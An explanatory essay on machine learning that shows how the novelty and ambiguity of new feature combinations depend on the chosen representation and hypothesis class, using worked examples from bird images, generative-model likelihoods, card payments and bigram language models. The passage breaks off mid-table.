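# New combinations of familiar features, and why their density depends on the representation

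## Two birds and two backgrounds: density, novelty and ambiguity in a small example

Machine-learning models learn from a set of examples, the training data, and then have to handle inputs outside that set. Some of these inputs contain something absent from the training data, such as an animal that appears in none of the pictures. Others are new only in how their parts are combined. A new combination of familiar features is an input whose features each occurred in training but never, or almost never, together. Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, use the example of a purple giraffe, which people could recognise without having seen one or heard the phrase, because they know both purple and giraffes.

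Engineers would like a warning when an input falls outside what the training data can support, so that the model can abstain or a person can take over. A novelty signal is a score that rises when an input has low density (roughly, when the training data make it improbable) or lies far from the training data. An ambiguity signal is a score that rises when rules that all fit the training data give different answers for the input. On new combinations of familiar features, one signal often rises without the other. Both also depend on choices that the training data leave open. Novelty depends on how we describe the input, and ambiguity depends on which rules we consider.

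Suppose a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, is trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Every waterbird in its training data is on water and every landbird is on land. It is then shown a photograph of a duck standing in a meadow. Half the training pictures show waterbirds and half show land, so only the pairing is unfamiliar. Given the training data, it is defensible to call this photograph impossible, and also defensible to call it exactly as probable as any other picture, because both answers follow from correct arithmetic.

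### Descriptions and densities

A feature is a property of an input that can vary separately from others; here the features are the kind of bird and the background. A representation is the description of an input that we use to compute a quantity. It may consist of pixels, parts such as beaks and ponds, the internal features that a neural network computes, or a list of attributes. None of these options is neutral, and Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a photograph is an arbitrary description of the scene, since it depends on lighting, camera position, lens and sensor. Engineers have also trained classifiers on compressed and even encrypted images, keeping the same labels.

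Density is how much probability the training distribution (the source of the training examples) puts near an input in a given representation. If the representation is discrete, with separate values, the density is the probability. If it is continuous, like exact pixel brightness, changing the representation can change the density even when no information is lost. The change-of-variables formula gives the factor by which it changes.

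The simplest novelty signal is density itself. One picks a density threshold such that, say, 95% of the training distribution's probability lies at points above it, and treats every input with a lower density as an outlier. Other signals use distance from the training data, which depends on the description just as much. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, note that an input can differ little from the others in raw pixels but a great deal in a network's learned features.

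### Four probabilities for one duck

Suppose half the training pictures show waterbirds on water and the other half show landbirds on land. (The Waterbirds image benchmark uses the same bird types and backgrounds.) Bird and background are then perfectly correlated, so we cannot tell from the data which one the label follows. A joint table of how often each pair occurs has two empty cells.

| | Water | Land |
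|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 0.5 | 0 |
| Landbird | 0 | 0.5 |

On this description the duck in the meadow has probability 0.

We can also describe the picture by its bird and its background separately, with no record of which went with which. Waterbirds have a frequency of 0.5, and so do land backgrounds. Treating the two features as independent gives the pair a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Every other pair also gets 0.25, including a waterbird on water, so the duck in the meadow is now exactly as probable as the pictures in the training data. Mahon and colleagues make the general point that a model that has learned the joint distribution gives an unseen pair a probability of about zero, while a factored model gives it the product of the separate probabilities, which is above zero whenever each feature occurred.

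A representation could also keep only the background. The duck's photograph would then count as a picture of land, which has probability 0.5. Another could keep only the feature "bird matches background", which holds in every training picture but not in this one.

| Representation | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|
| Bird and background jointly | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bird and background separately, frequencies multiplied | 0.25 | 0.25 |
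| Background alone | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Whether bird matches background | 0 | 1 |

The product gives the duck in the meadow a probability of 0.25, but it also gives each training picture only 0.25, where the joint table gives 0.5. Each training picture therefore carries 2 bits of surprise under the product and 1 bit under the joint table. A learner that only maximises the probability of its training data will end up with the joint table, provided it can represent one. If a model still gives the duck in the meadow a substantial probability, the explanation has to involve how the model works or what else it learned, not just the counts.

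The product also depends on the choice of features. Each picture can instead be described by its bird and by whether the bird matches its background. This loses no information, because a waterbird that doesn't match its background, for example, must be on land. Waterbirds still have frequency 0.5, but mismatches have frequency 0, so the product for the duck in the meadow falls from 0.25 to 0. The instruction to "treat the features separately" is therefore incomplete until someone decides what the features are.

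The zero in the joint table also depends on the choice to sort photographs into four bins, so we shouldn't treat that table as the objective description and the others as distortions. With one bin per exact photograph, tomorrow's picture of a duck on a pond would also have probability 0, because no training picture matches it pixel for pixel. Le Lan and Dinh point out that, in general, probabilities of this kind don't change when the bins are renamed, but do depend on a deliberate choice of how to divide up the inputs.

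Mahon and colleagues tested whether trained networks keep familiar features separate. They left chosen pairs of shape and size out of the training images, then checked whether a small classifier could predict shape and size from a network's internal representation of the missing pairs. The results were mostly poor. On dSprites, a set of black-and-white images of simple shapes, a method that learns from labels for the features scored 99.56% when the test images were a random sample and 0% on the missing pairs, on a scale where 0 is chance. The best score for getting both features right on missing pairs, across all their models and three datasets, was about 30%. So one can't assume that a network's own representation keeps features separate, as the second row of the table does, even when each feature is familiar.

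### Sixteen rules, of which four fit

Ambiguity calls for a different calculation, with rules in place of probabilities. A rule, or hypothesis, gives every input a label, and the hypothesis class is the set of rules that a learner is able to choose from. The rules in the class that get every training example right form what researchers call the version space. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) defines it as

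V = { h in H : h(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every training example i },

where H is the hypothesis class, h a rule, xᵢ an input and yᵢ its label. For a new input, one collects the labels that the members of V give it. If there is only one such label, the data and the class between them settle the answer. If there are several, the input is ambiguous.

The most permissive class contains every way of labelling the four cells of the joint table. Each cell can take either label, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 rules. The training data fix the labels of two cells and leave the other two free, so 4 rules remain.

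| Rule that fits the training data | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the bird | waterbird | landbird |
| Follow the background | landbird | waterbird |
| "Waterbird" if either the bird or the background suggests it | waterbird | waterbird |
| "Waterbird" only if both suggest it | landbird | landbird |

Two of the four rules label the duck in the meadow a waterbird, and the other two label it a landbird.

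If we now allow only rules that use at most one feature, bird or background, there are six: two that give every picture the same label, one that follows the bird, one that follows the background, and the reverses of those last two. Only the bird rule and the background rule fit the data, and they give the duck opposite labels, so its label is still ambiguous. If we allow only rules that use just the bird, exactly one fits the data. With no second fitting rule to give a different label, an ambiguity signal computed over this class cannot rise.

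A class of rules that use only the background also contains exactly one rule that fits the training pictures, and if the label really depends on the bird, that rule gets the duck wrong. Agreement among the fitting rules is therefore only as reliable as the choice of class. The feature "bird matches background" makes the duck stand out most sharply, but no rule that uses it alone fits, because it has the same value in all the training pictures and they carry two different labels.

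Ambiguity depends on the hypothesis class, just as density depends on the representation. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* gives an example in which each rule is a rectangle that labels the points inside it positive. If the sides must be parallel to the axes, all the rectangles that fit the data agree on the label of each of two new points. If tilted rectangles are also allowed, the same data no longer determine the label of either point.

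If the class contains every possible labelling of a table, the cells with probability 0 are exactly the ambiguous ones. All the rules that fit the training data agree on the label of a cell with training examples, while a cell without any gets each label from exactly half of those rules. The two signals can differ when the rules use less information than the novelty signal, as when the rules use only the bird and novelty comes from the joint table of birds and backgrounds. They can also differ when the novelty signal uses less information than the rules, or when the unusual cells contain a few training examples.

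Extra labels quickly reduce this ambiguity. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) trains sets of classifiers that fit the same data but differ on new inputs. In its example of cows on grass and camels on sand, one labelled picture of a cow in the desert is enough to choose between an animal classifier and a background classifier. For the duck, the effect of a label again depends on which rules are considered. Among the one-feature rules, the label "waterbird" leaves only the bird rule. Among all 16 rules, it leaves two, which still differ on a landbird on water.

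*Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, by Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, gives an example using real photographs. They trained an image classifier on tanks photographed on bright days and forests photographed on dark days, and it separated the training pictures perfectly, apparently by brightness. Their algorithm then produced a second classifier that also fitted the labels. The most ambiguous new images were those on which the two classifiers disagreed, and two such images were enough to show which classifier was detecting tanks. The post doesn't explain how the algorithm works, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence for a method.

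"Ambiguity" has another meaning in the literature on classifiers that can abstain. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini et al., 2021) distinguishes novelty rejection, for inputs too unlike the training examples, from ambiguity rejection, for regions where the model can't recover the true relation between input and label. This ambiguity arises when inputs with the same description have different labels, or when the true rule lies outside the hypothesis class. More data of the same kind would fix neither problem. The duck's ambiguity is different because the true rule is in the class and the description is adequate, but the training data lack an example that separates the rules.

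### When a few pictures break the pairing

A correlation is incomplete if a few examples break it, as when 5 in every 100 waterbirds are on land and 5 in every 100 landbirds are on water. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) measures the share of the data on which a misleading rule agrees with the true one. For the background rule, that share is 0.95 in this example, compared with 1 when the correlation is complete. At 0.5, the background would carry no information about the label.

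Mismatches now have a probability of 0.05, so the joint table gives the duck in the meadow a probability of 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. This is 19 times lower than the 0.475 for a waterbird on water, so a novelty signal based on the joint table can still detect the difference. The product of the separate frequencies is still 0.25, and the background alone still gives 0.5.

The number of rules that fit changes far more. All four cells now contain training pictures, so only 1 of the 16 rules fits perfectly, the one that labels each picture by its bird. In the joint table, with every labelling allowed, the duck is now improbable, but its label is completely unambiguous.

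That conclusion depends on requiring a perfect fit. Real data contain labelling mistakes, and learners usually have to tolerate some error. Lee and colleagues therefore work with the set of all rules whose average error is at most some small tolerance. Here the background rule is wrong on 5% of pictures, while the "either" rule and the "both" rule are wrong on 2.5% each. With a tolerance below 2.5%, only the bird rule remains. From 2.5% up to just under 5%, three rules remain, and they split two to one in favour of "waterbird" for the duck. At 5%, all four rules remain and the split is even again, so the exceptions no longer reduce the ambiguity.

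Ambiguity also depends on the description. Of the pictures on land, 95% show landbirds and 5% show waterbirds. A learner that uses only the background cannot tell them apart, however many photographs it has, so the pictures are ambiguous in Hendrickx and colleagues' sense. The two classes no longer overlap when the description includes the bird.

### Novel or not, ambiguous or not

Once these choices are specified, all four combinations of the two verdicts are easy to produce. The table below again assumes the complete correlation and counts a picture as novel if it is less probable than the training pictures.

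| | Ambiguous | Not ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| **Novel** | A waterbird on land. Representation: joint table (probability 0). Class: all 16 rules; the 4 that fit split evenly. | A waterbird on water at night, when all the training pictures date from daytime. Representation: joint table of bird, background and light (probability 0). Class: rules that use only bird and background; all 4 that fit agree. |
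| **Not novel** | A landbird on water. Representation: separate frequencies, multiplied (0.25, as for every pair). Class: rules that use one feature; the 2 that fit disagree. | A waterbird on water. Representation: joint table (0.5). Class: all 16 rules; the 4 that fit agree. |

These verdicts depend on how density is estimated and which rules are allowed, as well as on the photographs. If the rules can also use light, the night picture becomes ambiguous. There are 256 ways to label the eight cells, and 64 of them fit the data. Of those, 32 give the night picture one label and 32 give it the other. The duck in the meadow can receive any combination of the two verdicts. It is novel and ambiguous in the example as shown, but novel and unambiguous if the rules use only the bird. If density is estimated from the separate frequencies of bird and background instead of the joint table, it is no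 longer novel, and the choice of rules still decides whether it is ambiguous.

### Scoring a novelty detector

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Researchers test a detector by mixing normal and abnormal inputs and checking how well its scores separate them, and they mostly report two numbers.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector scores a random abnormal input above a random normal one, with ties counting half. Chance performance is 50% and perfect performance is 100%.

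FPR95 is the share of abnormal inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs, so lower is better.

Suppose bird and background are again completely correlated in the training pictures, which are the normal inputs, and the abnormal inputs are waterbirds on land. A detector that uses the joint table, or the feature "bird matches background", has an AUROC of 100% and an FPR95 of 0%. A detector that uses the separate frequencies, or the background alone, gives every picture the same score. Its AUROC is 50%, and its FPR95 is 100% because any threshold that accepts the normal pictures also accepts the waterbirds on land. All of these detectors use the exact frequencies, so more training data would not help the ones that fail.

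Something similar happens with learned features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart and then used distance in its internal features to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because the training task didn't require a feature that separates dogs from cats. They also object to detectors that rely on a classifier's uncertainty about the label, because a cat-dog classifier may be confident about an airplane that shares the features it uses. Likewise, a classifier that has learned the background rule can label the duck in the meadow a landbird with full confidence. That confidence gives no sign that the pairing is new or that another rule fitted the training data equally well.

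## Photographs and house numbers: how re-describing an input changes its density

The probabilities for the duck in the meadow came from a table with four cells. Nobody has such a table for raw photographs, so researchers train a generative model, a neural network that learns the distribution of its training images and can produce new ones like them. Several kinds of generative model also give a density for any image, which researchers call the image's likelihood. An obvious way to detect novelty is to look for inputs with low density, and Christopher Bishop suggested this for neural networks in 1994. For a long time, the main obstacle seemed to be the lack of a good enough model.

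In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow is a normalizing flow, a model that turns an image into a vector of simple random noise through invertible steps, so the image's density can be computed exactly. They then measured the likelihood Glow assigned to images from SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers in the same format.

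"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" reports likelihood in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits the model needs to encode each pixel value, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 on new CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.389 on house numbers. Each image has 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, which makes the density higher for the house numbers by a factor of about 2 to the power 3,300. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing (1.833 bits against 2.958). Two other families of generative model, PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders, showed the same effect. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give the photographs a higher likelihood.

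Generative models trained on CIFAR-10 have assigned higher density to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. House numbers should have been easy to detect as outliers, since they are not a new combination of anything in CIFAR-10.

### Four explanations

One possible explanation is that the learned density is wrong. Nalisnick and colleagues averaged the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models and found nearly the same gap. They also found it at every stage of training. Neither check rules out an error common to all the models. Le Lan and Dinh describe a contemporary paper that attributes the gap to misestimation, assuming that the normal and abnormal distributions do not overlap. They doubt this assumption because adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to either collection gives it some density everywhere in pixel space.

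Another explanation concerns typical sets. A Gaussian distribution in d dimensions with variance 1 in each has its highest density at the centre, but nearly all its samples lie about √d from the centre, because there is so much more volume out there. With 3,072 dimensions that distance is about 55, and the density at the centre is e^1536 times the density at that distance. An input at the centre would have a far higher likelihood than a typical sample and still look nothing like one.

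Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed flagging likelihoods that are unusual in either direction. Their test averages the negative log-likelihood over a batch of inputs, compares it with the average over the training data, and rejects the batch if the difference is larger than usual for held-out normal batches. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected 42% of house-number batches of size two and all batches of size ten, with a false alarm rate of 1%. But with a PixelCNN trained on clothing, it rejected only 1% of batches from a collection called NotMNIST, even at size 25. NotMNIST had almost exactly the same spread of likelihoods as the clothing, so no test that uses only the likelihood could have done much better.

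Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, attribute the high likelihoods of some unfamiliar images to their low complexity. They took images of random noise and averaged the pixels over larger and larger blocks until only a single colour remained. The likelihood rose at each step. Across their data sets, the size of an image after lossless compression had a correlation below −0.9 with its likelihood under models trained on CIFAR-10. House numbers are simple pictures, so they receive high likelihoods. On this evidence, a compression program would detect novel images about as poorly as the generative model does.

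The design of the model matters too. In a flow, the log-likelihood is the sum of a term for the noise vector and a term for how much the network expands or shrinks space around the image. The second term was higher for the house numbers, so Nalisnick and colleagues built a version of Glow in which it is the same for every image. The house numbers still had the higher likelihood. For this restricted model, they could show roughly why this happens. The two collections have similar average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less around them, and under an approximation this is enough to give them the higher likelihood whatever the model's parameters. Moving the pixels of any image towards mid-grey also raised its likelihood. *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks* (NeurIPS 2020) attributed the problem to low-level image features that dominate the likelihood, and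 tried using only the last stage of a Glow network instead.

These explanations are compatible, and most of them leave open the possibility that a better model, or a better way of interpreting its likelihood, would solve the problem.

### A perfect density would not settle it

Le Lan and Dinh ask what would happen if the learned density were exactly correct. They start from ordinary classification, where storing a photograph in another format does not change its label, provided the pixels can be recovered. With unlimited data and an unlimited model, a classifier should therefore assign the same label in either format. Under their invariance principle, a novelty detector with infinite data and capacity should likewise give the same result after any continuous invertible re-description of the input.

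Density does not obey it. Suppose x is the original description of an input and z = f(x) the new one, with f invertible. The change-of-variables formula gives the new density:

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |det J(x)|.

Here p_X is the density in the old description and p_Z the density in the new one. J(x) is the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each new coordinate with respect to each old one. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f scales volume near x. The density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where f squeezes them together. In one dimension, the factor is the absolute value of the slope of f.

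Suppose a measurement x between 0 and 1 has density 2x, so high values are more common than low ones. The points 0.1 and 0.9 have densities 0.2 and 1.8. If we record z = x² instead, the new density is the old density divided by the slope of x². Both are 2x, so the new density is 1 everywhere. If we record z = x⁴, the slope is 4x³ and the new density, in terms of x, is 1/(2x²).

| Original value | Density of x | Density of x² | Density of x⁴ |
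|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.62 |

The columns contain the same information, because x can be recovered from x² or x⁴. But a detector that flags the least dense 5% of the data flags values of x below 0.224 when it uses x, and values of x above 0.975 when it uses x⁴. When it uses x², it has no basis for flagging anything.

Squaring makes the density uniform because the share of the data below x is x², and replacing each value with the share of the data below it always produces a uniform distribution. In several dimensions, the same method works one coordinate at a time. The first coordinate becomes the share of the data below it, the second becomes the share below it among inputs with the same first coordinate, and so on. This method, called the Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement, turns any density into a uniform one under mild conditions, so any data set has a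 lossless description in which all inputs have the same density.

Le Lan and Dinh show how to change coordinates so that every point has whatever density one chooses. The target density s(x) need only be continuous and stay above some positive number. Their method keeps every coordinate except the last, which it replaces with the integral of p/s along that coordinate, where p is the true density. This spreads points out where p is above the target and packs them together where p is below it. The expansion factor is exactly p/s, so the new density is p divided by p/s, which is s.

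In the example with density 2x, let the target density be 0.1 for values between 0.632 and 0.671, which hold 5% of the data, and 1 everywhere else. A density detector with a 5% threshold then flags exactly that unremarkable stretch in the middle.

The typicality test has the same problem. Under the uniform description, every input has a log density of 0, equal to the average, so every input is typical. Under the description with the stretch in the middle, the average negative log density is 0.115. Inputs in the stretch have a value of 2.303 and all others have 0, so the stretch stands out again. The ring at distance √d around a Gaussian also depends on the description. If we describe points by their distance from the centre and their direction instead of the usual coordinates, the density at the centre becomes 0 and the peak moves out to the ring.

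Requiring a standard distribution, as flows do when they map images to Gaussian noise, isn't enough to fix the problem. Le Lan and Dinh prove that in two or more dimensions, for any normal point and any outlier, some continuous invertible map leaves the overall distribution unchanged but swaps the two points' densities.

A default description can also mislead a detector, even though people don't usually choose a description in order to fool one. Le Lan and Dinh give a small example with coloured pixels. Nearly all are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The white pixels stand out to the eye. In the computer's colour coordinates, however, the black shades spread over a volume a thousand times larger than the white ones, so black and white have the same density. As a result, both density and typicality pick out only the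 grey.

### Stretching, discarding and assuming independence

A representation can change an input's density in three ways. It can stretch the scale without losing information (as in the examples above), discard a feature, or treat features as independent when they are not. The last two matter most for new combinations, as the next example shows.

Suppose a bank describes each card payment by its size and its distance from the customer's home, both on a scale from 0 to 1 and divided at 0.5 into small and large, near and far. Small payments near home and large payments far away each make up 47.5% of the total, while small payments far away and large payments near home each make up 2.5%. If payments are spread evenly within each group, the density is 1.9 in the two common groups and 0.1 in the two rare ones. Large payments and payments near home are each common, but the combination is rare.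 In *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation*, Chan, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2022) mention fraud detection as a field where anomalies are unusual combinations like this, with no single extreme value.

Squeezing the upper half of the size scale to a nineteenth of its length multiplies the density of every large payment by 19. A large payment near home rises from 0.1 to 1.9 and ties with a small payment near home, so the order of the densities has changed, as it did with x⁴. But large payments far away have risen to 36.1, so large payments near home are still 19 times less dense than those far away. Stretching each feature by itself multiplies whole rows or columns of the table and cannot remove the pattern of pairing. Hiding the pattern requires stretching one feature by an amount that depends on the other, as Le Lan and Dinh's construction does. They also assume that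 the density is positive everywhere. If there had been no large payments near home, their density would be 0, and no such stretching would have raised it.

Discarding a feature or assuming the features are independent hides how they are paired, as it did for the duck. Every payment has a density of 1 if we use size alone or multiply the separate densities of size and distance.

Stretching a feature's scale doesn't change discrete probabilities. If we sort the payments into four bins, a large payment near home has probability 0.025 whatever units we use. Like the duck's probability, it still changes if we drop a feature, multiply separate frequencies or choose other bins. Le Lan and Dinh note that choosing bins for text includes deciding how to cut sentences into units, whether to merge the inflected forms of a word, and even which language to write in. Each of these choices can affect whether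 two nearly identical inputs count as the same.

So the duck in the meadow had four different probabilities because of decisions about which features to keep and whether to record them together, not because of anything like the x⁴ trick. In pixels all of these problems occur at once, so it is hard to tell which one caused a given failure.

### Is invariance too much to ask?

According to a discussion of Le Lan and Dinh's paper by appliedAI TransferLab, the ICLR conference rejected an earlier version mainly because the reviewers did not accept the invariance principle. TransferLab sides with the reviewers, with roughly the following argument. Some scientists know that the state of a new particle is a number between 0 and 1, and that states are evenly distributed except in one of n equal intervals, where they are half as common. They want to find that interval, but their instrument can only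 tell which of two particles has the higher state, so for each particle they record the share of others below it. This map makes every distribution uniform, so the records look the same wherever the sparse interval is, and more data cannot help the scientists find it.

A method that obeyed the invariance principle would have to give equally poor answers to scientists who could measure the state directly. With 100 intervals, there would be at least one position of the sparse interval for which no more than 2% of the region the method flagged was sparse. In one dimension, such a method amounts to a list of percentiles fixed in advance, such as "flag the top 5%", so its choices don't depend on where data are thin.

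Shell N°5's 2020 blog post *Anomaly Detection and Invertible Reparameterizations* makes a milder complaint, that it is unclear what one gains by demanding invariance to every re-description when a method might work well on the descriptions people use. The post proposes asking only for the invariances that the problem has. For example, the density of a system of particles should not change when someone rotates or shifts the whole system.

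The published paper keeps the principle. Le Lan and Dinh defend it by arguing that practitioners already rely on something like it. Practitioners apply density methods to pixels, or to features learned for another purpose, and rarely justify the choice. Leaving it unjustified makes sense only if an object's status as an outlier doesn't depend on how the object is represented. Le Lan and Dinh accept that a good representation helps a learner with limited data, but they expect its influence to vanish with infinite data.

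The two sides are closer than the rejection suggests. The particle argument proves that data from normal cases alone cannot identify the outliers in a way that holds under every re-description. Le Lan and Dinh reach much the same result when they conclude that density methods need explicit prior knowledge. The two sides still disagree about whether choosing a good representation is an acceptable way to supply that knowledge. The principle is a poor requirement for working detectors, as the reviewers thought, but it is useful for exposing the assumptions behind a detector. A density threshold on pixels depends on pixel distances being the right ones, and it is fair to ask why they should be.

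### Density ratios and the choice of reference

Re-describing an input does not change the ratio of two densities at that input. If p is the density of the training data and q is the density of some reference distribution, a change from x to z divides both by the same expansion factor, which cancels in the ratio p/q. For the earlier measurement with density 2x and a reference that is uniform in x, so that q = 1, the ratios at 0.1 and 0.9 are 0.2 and 1.8. In terms of x⁴, the data densities at those points are 50 and 0.617 and the reference densities are 250 and 0.343, so the ratios are still 0.2 and 1.8.

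But if a colleague chooses a reference that is uniform in x⁴, the ratios are 50 and 0.62 in every description, and 0.9 again looks like the more unusual value. The disagreement is now about the reference instead of the scale. Chan and colleagues conclude more generally that choosing a reference is largely equivalent to choosing a representation. An ordinary density threshold is also a ratio test, with a reference that is uniform in whatever coordinates the data come in. The advantage of using a ratio is that it makes the choice of reference explicit.

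In principle, the reference should be the distribution of the abnormal inputs one expects. Chan and colleagues point out that if examples of these inputs are available, one can train a classifier to separate them from normal data and calculate the ratio from its output. Usually there are too few examples, so people use substitutes. Serrà and colleagues use a general-purpose image compressor, treating the length of the compressed file as a negative log probability. Their score is the number of bits the generative model uses for an image minus the number the compressor uses. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950.

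The compressor correction helped far less with CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs of other kinds of objects. The AUROC rose from 0.582 to 0.736 with Glow, and from 0.526 to 0.535 with a PixelCNN++ model. The compressor corrects for simplicity, and these photographs are about as complex as the training ones. The correction would presumably also do little for the duck in the meadow, since that image should take about as many bits to compress as a landbird in the same meadow. Detecting the unusual pairing would require a different reference, such as the distribution in which the features vary independently. For the card payments, that reference has density 1 everywhere, so a large payment near home gets a ratio of 0.1 and a small one gets 1.9, and rescaling either feature doesn't change these ratios. But this requires someone to list the features, which a density on pixels was supposed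 to make unnecessary.

### Likelihood since 2025

Recent papers treat the 2018 result as established and raw likelihood as a weak score, though researchers still use raw likelihood. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) calls the result the "likelihood paradox" and objects that the standard remedies, including typicality, complexity corrections and likelihood ratios, still reduce a model's output to one or a few numbers. It uses probabilistic circuits, which are models that combine simple distributions through sums and products, and compares batches by the likelihoods at every node of the circuit. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), a benchmark on recordings of brain activity, still includes likelihood and typicality among its methods. Another of its methods measures how unusual the likelihood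 is in combination with the noise and volume terms that make it up.

Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, call likelihoods "notoriously unreliable" for detecting abnormal inputs. They report that a flow sends such inputs to noise vectors that are very unlike random noise, in ways that the likelihood does not capture. Their method tests whether the noise vector of a single input looks like a draw from the noise distribution. It needs no abnormal examples, and they find that it does not share the likelihood's bias towards simple images. Le Lan and Dinh's result about trading densities implies that the method cannot be guaranteed to work, because a different map to the same noise could send an abnormal input to an ordinary noise vector. Whether it works depends on the particular maps that trained flows learn, which is an empirical question.

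Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) prove in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that likelihood is the optimal detector if abnormal inputs are uniformly distributed. A distribution that is uniform in pixels is generally not uniform in another description, so the theorem gives different detectors in different spaces, and one has to decide in which space abnormal inputs are plausibly uniform. To test whether the earlier failures came from using pixels, Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the internal features of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and compared its likelihood with leading detection methods. A classifier's features rescale some differences between images and discard others, so even a very good density model can detect a new pairing only if both members of the pair are still present in the features.

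## New pairs of familiar words: how language models give them probability

Unlike photographs, text is already divided into parts. We can count how often each word and each pair of words occurs, then trace how a new pair gets its probability from those counts.

In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), the linguist Noam Chomsky compared the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same five words in reverse order, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Both are nonsense, but only the first is grammatical. Chomsky thought it fair to assume that neither sentence, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English. He concluded that a statistical model would reject both as equally "remote" from English, and so could not tell which one was grammatical.

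Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, points out that this argument rests on the unstated assumption that a probabilistic model must give probability zero to anything absent from its data, as the simplest models do.

### Pairs with a count of zero

A language model assigns probabilities to text, usually by predicting each word from the words before it. A bigram model uses only the one word before. *Language Modeling* (2016), a set of course notes, gives the standard estimate as a ratio of counts:

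p(w | u) = c(uw) / c(u•),

where c(uw) is the number of times word w follows word u, and c(u•) is the number of times any word follows u.

Suppose the training text consists of ten short sentences: "green leaves grow" four times, "new ideas grow" four times and "new leaves grow" twice. The table shows how often each word follows another. ("Green" and "new" never follow anything.)

| First word | then "leaves" | then "ideas" | then "grow" | Total |
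|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| new | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| leaves | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| ideas | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Both words in "green ideas" are familiar, but the pair has a count of 0, so p(ideas | green) = 0/4 = 0. The reversed pair, "ideas green", also gets 0, so the model gives both orders the same probability, as in Chomsky's example. The model multiplies the probabilities of each step in a sentence, so a single unseen pair gives the whole sentence a probability of 0.

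The usual fix is smoothing, which moves some probability from the pairs that occurred to those that didn't. The oldest version adds 1 to every count. With five words in the vocabulary, the probability of "ideas" after "green" becomes (0 + 1)/(4 + 5) = 0.11, and the probability of "leaves" after "green" falls from 1 to 0.56. Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, notes that this takes too much probability from the pairs that did occur, because so many pairs have a count of zero.

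Other methods use single-word frequencies. Backoff uses the frequency of the second word alone when the pair is too rare for a reliable estimate. Interpolation always mixes the pair estimate with the second word's own frequency, for example with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. "Ideas" makes up 4 of the 30 words in the text, so after "green" it gets a probability of 0.2 × 4/30 = 0.027.

Smoothing is older than Chomsky's argument. Pereira notes that one of the earliest methods, by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, was published in 1953. Smoothing refutes the claim that an unseen sentence must have probability zero, but these simple versions don't help much with the comparison Chomsky cared about. Adding one also gives "ideas green" a probability of 0.11, and interpolation also gives it 0.027.

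Interpolation at a fixed weight always produces this tie when none of the pairs in the sentences has ever occurred. The pair estimates are then all zero, so each sentence's probability is the product of its single-word frequencies times a constant. A product doesn't depend on the order of its factors, so Chomsky's two sentences get exactly the same probability. The same calculation gave every pairing of bird and background 0.25. It uses only the frequencies of the individual parts, so it misses word order just as it missed the mismatch.

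### Sixteen classes

To separate the two orders, a model has to carry over something about "green" from words that behave like it. A class-based model does this by putting a hidden class between one word and the next. Pereira writes the probability of a pair as

p(x, y) = p(x) Σ_c p(y | c) p(c | x).

Given the word x, the model picks a class c, and the class alone determines the probabilities of the next word y. The classes are hidden because nobody labels them. Expectation-maximization starts with arbitrary class probabilities and adjusts them step by step to make the training text more probable.

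With two classes, the ten sentences are most probable if "green" and "new" share one class and "leaves" and "ideas" share the other. Words in the first class are followed by "leaves" 6 times and "ideas" 4 times, so "ideas" now has a probability of 0.4 after "green". Words in the second class are always followed by "grow", so "green" still has a probability of 0 after "ideas".

| Estimate of the second word given the first | "green leaves" | "green ideas" | "ideas green" |
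|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pair counts | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Add one to each count | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
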